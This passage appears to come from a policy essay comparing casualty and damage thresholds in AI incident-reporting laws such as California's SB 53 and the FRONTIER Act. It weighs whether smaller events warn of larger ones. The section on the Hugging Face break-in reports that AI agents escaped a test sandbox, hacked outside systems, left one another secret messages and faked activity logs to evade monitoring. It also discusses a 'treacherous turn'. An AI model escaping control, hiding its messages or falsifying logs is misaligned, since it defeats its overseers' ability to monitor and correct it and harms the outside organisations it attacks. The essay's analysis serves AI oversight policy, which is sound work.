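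| Definition | Casualties | Multiple of 50 | Damage | Multiple of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 1 | More than $1 billion | 1 |
| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 dead | 2 | More than $1 billion | 1 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | At least 40 | Hundreds of billions of dollars | At least 200 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, clear cases | 10 million dead | 200,000 | $10 trillion | 10,000 |
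| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | About 830 million dead | About 17 million | None given | – |
| Human extinction | About 8.3 billion dead | About 166 million | – | – |

### The precursor argument

One could defend a threshold far below all these figures by treating smaller events as precursors, which give warning of larger ones or lead towards them. The argument has three steps:

1. The capabilities that could kill 50 people are often the ones that could kill millions.
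2. Smaller events are more common than larger ones, so they will probably come first.
3. Duties that start at 50 casualties will therefore produce plans and warnings in time to prevent the worst.

None of the laws' sponsors seems to have used the whole argument to defend the figure of 50, but several people have made parts of it. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that prompt incident reports help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this view, SB 53 is a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Representative Trahan wrote that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system," according to CFO Dive, and she cited break-ins that had injured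 nobody when she called for hearings on the FRONTIER Act.

Nuclear regulators have developed the idea furthest. Since 1979 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that looks for precursors to reactor accidents. It generally counts an event that had at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage, even if nobody was hurt.

### Does the same capability lead to fifty deaths and to millions?

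OpenAI's policies suggest that a low threshold often does help, up to a point. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is the company's safety plan under SB 53 and uses the law's figures. The two documents define catastrophe very differently, but OpenAI tests for nearly the same biological and chemical capabilities under both. In each, a model reaches the middle level if it helps a person with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the top level if it helps an expert develop a dangerous new one, or if it can do all the laboratory work itself. In this area, OpenAI would look for much the same warning signs whether its threshold was 50 deaths or several thousand.

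The link between thousands of deaths and millions is weaker. OpenAI's policy associates the middle level with more frequent attacks using known agents, and only the top level with "millions of deaths". A nerve agent can't reproduce, so the toll depends on how much attackers can make and spread. A contagious disease isn't limited in this way because it spreads from person to person. A company could therefore have a good plan for chemical attacks and still be unprepared for an engineered pandemic.

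Another danger, AI speeding up its own development, has no obvious 50-casualty version. OpenAI also tracks this ability. Its top level includes a model that makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. This could hurt nobody directly but make later models much harder to control. SB 53 would cover it only if it could foreseeably lead to harm through a listed pathway, such as a model evading control. Singer and colleagues argue that California will need to respond to such self-improvement separately.

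### Do smaller disasters come first?

On the terrorism pattern that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, in which a toll ten times as large is about a third as likely, the share of attacks with more than 50 deaths that kill at least N people is roughly

(50 / N)<sup>0.5</sup>.

By this estimate, the first attack to kill more than 50 people would have only about a 0.7 percent chance of killing a million or more. But it would have a 16 percent chance of killing at least 2,000, which is already severe harm by OpenAI's definition.

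The pattern comes from past terrorism, so it may not hold for a new technology. It is least reliable for contagious diseases, because an outbreak that has killed 50 people may still be growing. If deaths doubled every five days, 50 would become more than 50,000 in 50 days. A report at the fiftieth death could help doctors contain the disease, but it would come too late to prevent its release. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about AI in general. Aviation and other industries improved by learning from accidents, but irreversible or global harm would leave little chance to do that.

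A model might also give no warning because it has learned to hide its intentions. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. Earlier, less capable models might make clumsy attempts first, but developers can't rely on that.

Past industrial disasters often had precursors, though these usually caused far fewer than 50 casualties. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread what was happening and cut off emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, and nobody was hurt. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island. At Bhopal, a gas leak killed one worker in 1981, three years before the disaster that killed thousands.

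A reporting threshold of 50 casualties would have missed both warnings. Even reporting them might not have been enough. People in the nuclear industry knew about Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, but the lesson did not reach the operators who needed it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of how well they could find and exploit software weaknesses. They got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

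The incident came nowhere near either threshold. There are no known casualties, and although the agents copied private code and obtained login credentials, they do not seem to have destroyed much, if anything. No one has published an estimate of the cost, but even a $10 million repair bill would be 1 percent of the damage threshold.

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The next table compares the hack with the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

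| Kind of incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | No |
| Loss of control | No, because it caused no death or injury | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable | Arguable |
| Stolen or improperly accessed weights | No, because it caused no death or injury | Only if the agents gained access to a frontier model's weights |

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI also concludes that only the deception category might apply under SB 53. Mission Local, citing the research nonprofit METR, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like an attempt to deceive a developer and evade its monitoring. The test was meant to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that deliberately provoke deception probably wouldn't apply.

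OpenAI would still have to report the deception only if it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". It arguably did, since agents that attack a company on their own initiative might next attack a hospital or a power grid, but only if such an attack could foreseeably cross the death or dollar threshold. The thresholds can therefore exempt an incident from reporting even in a category that requires no harm.

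The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would set lower thresholds, requiring reports of events that cause 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. It would also require reports of some events that cause no harm, such as a loss of control. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", which would probably exclude the incident the paper describes.

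SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover it. That bill required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways its user had not requested. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener thinks choosing a narrower law was a mistake. European law may also have required a report, as Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, though it may not cover similar incidents in future.

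### Would a report have come in time?

The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours, but a report on the break-in itself would have given the government little new information. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents were responsible and announced this the next day.

Reports on earlier events could have been more useful. OpenAI's technical report describes agents getting around controls to reach the internet by May 26, and a company team noticed some forbidden internet access around that time. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. The staff shut the service down and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed two days later. On July 8, agents began using another weakness in the same service to get out.

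If the events of late May counted as a loss of control, a federal report would have been due about six weeks before the break-in. A report on the July 5 discovery would have been due on July 8, the day the agents began to get out. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but the leaders handling incidents did not understand what the agents' messages meant at the time, so they might not have recognised a reportable event. The FRONTIER Act also does not define "loss of control", and a company could argue that a failure it had quickly contained did not qualify.

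Events after the announcement are better evidence that harmless incidents can be useful warnings. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, CFO Dive reports. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes further disclosures by other AI companies. OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent to computing costs and made it compulsory for training its most capable models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the main model behind the breach because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

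These companies learned from an incident with no casualties, and they did so because OpenAI published it. A confidential report to the state might not have led Anthropic to check its own records.

### Could a low figure distract from the worst dangers?

Some people worry that a law that starts at 50 casualties will draw attention away from much larger risks. Suppose a company sees a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 60 people and a 0.01 percent chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million. On average, the attack would cause 0.6 deaths and the pandemic 1,000. SB 53 puts both in the same category and does not require stronger precautions against the pandemic. A company with a small safety team could work equally on both and still comply.

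OpenAI says it sets a high threshold so that the most severe risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude", though it also says it works on smaller risks.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a more radical argument in 1984. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people would think the opposite. His reason was that only the second war would prevent all future generations from living. If he was right, extinction is far worse than the 166-million-fold ratio suggests.

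Many precautions, including monitoring, protect against both small and large harms, so the worry is less serious than it would be if those precautions competed. OpenAI's 2025 policy warned that a model able to bypass test environments or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control "all other risks". Yet OpenAI, which was planning for disasters that could kill thousands, had not monitored the model that attacked Hugging Face.

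A company also seems unlikely to plan for 50 deaths and ignore millions just because a law starts at 50. OpenAI published its SB 53 plan in May 2026 and says its older policy remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In the SB 53 plan, OpenAI gives the casualty threshold as 50 "fatalities", leaving out serious injuries, though it says elsewhere that the plan covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them.

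A more realistic danger is that promises about smaller risks become easier to enforce under the law than promises about extreme ones. OpenAI's older policy commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI chose a different document as its SB 53 plan, so breaking that promise may not violate the law. Lawmakers could keep 50 casualties as the minimum for planning and also require companies to state, in the legally binding plan, when they would stop developing a model that could kill millions.
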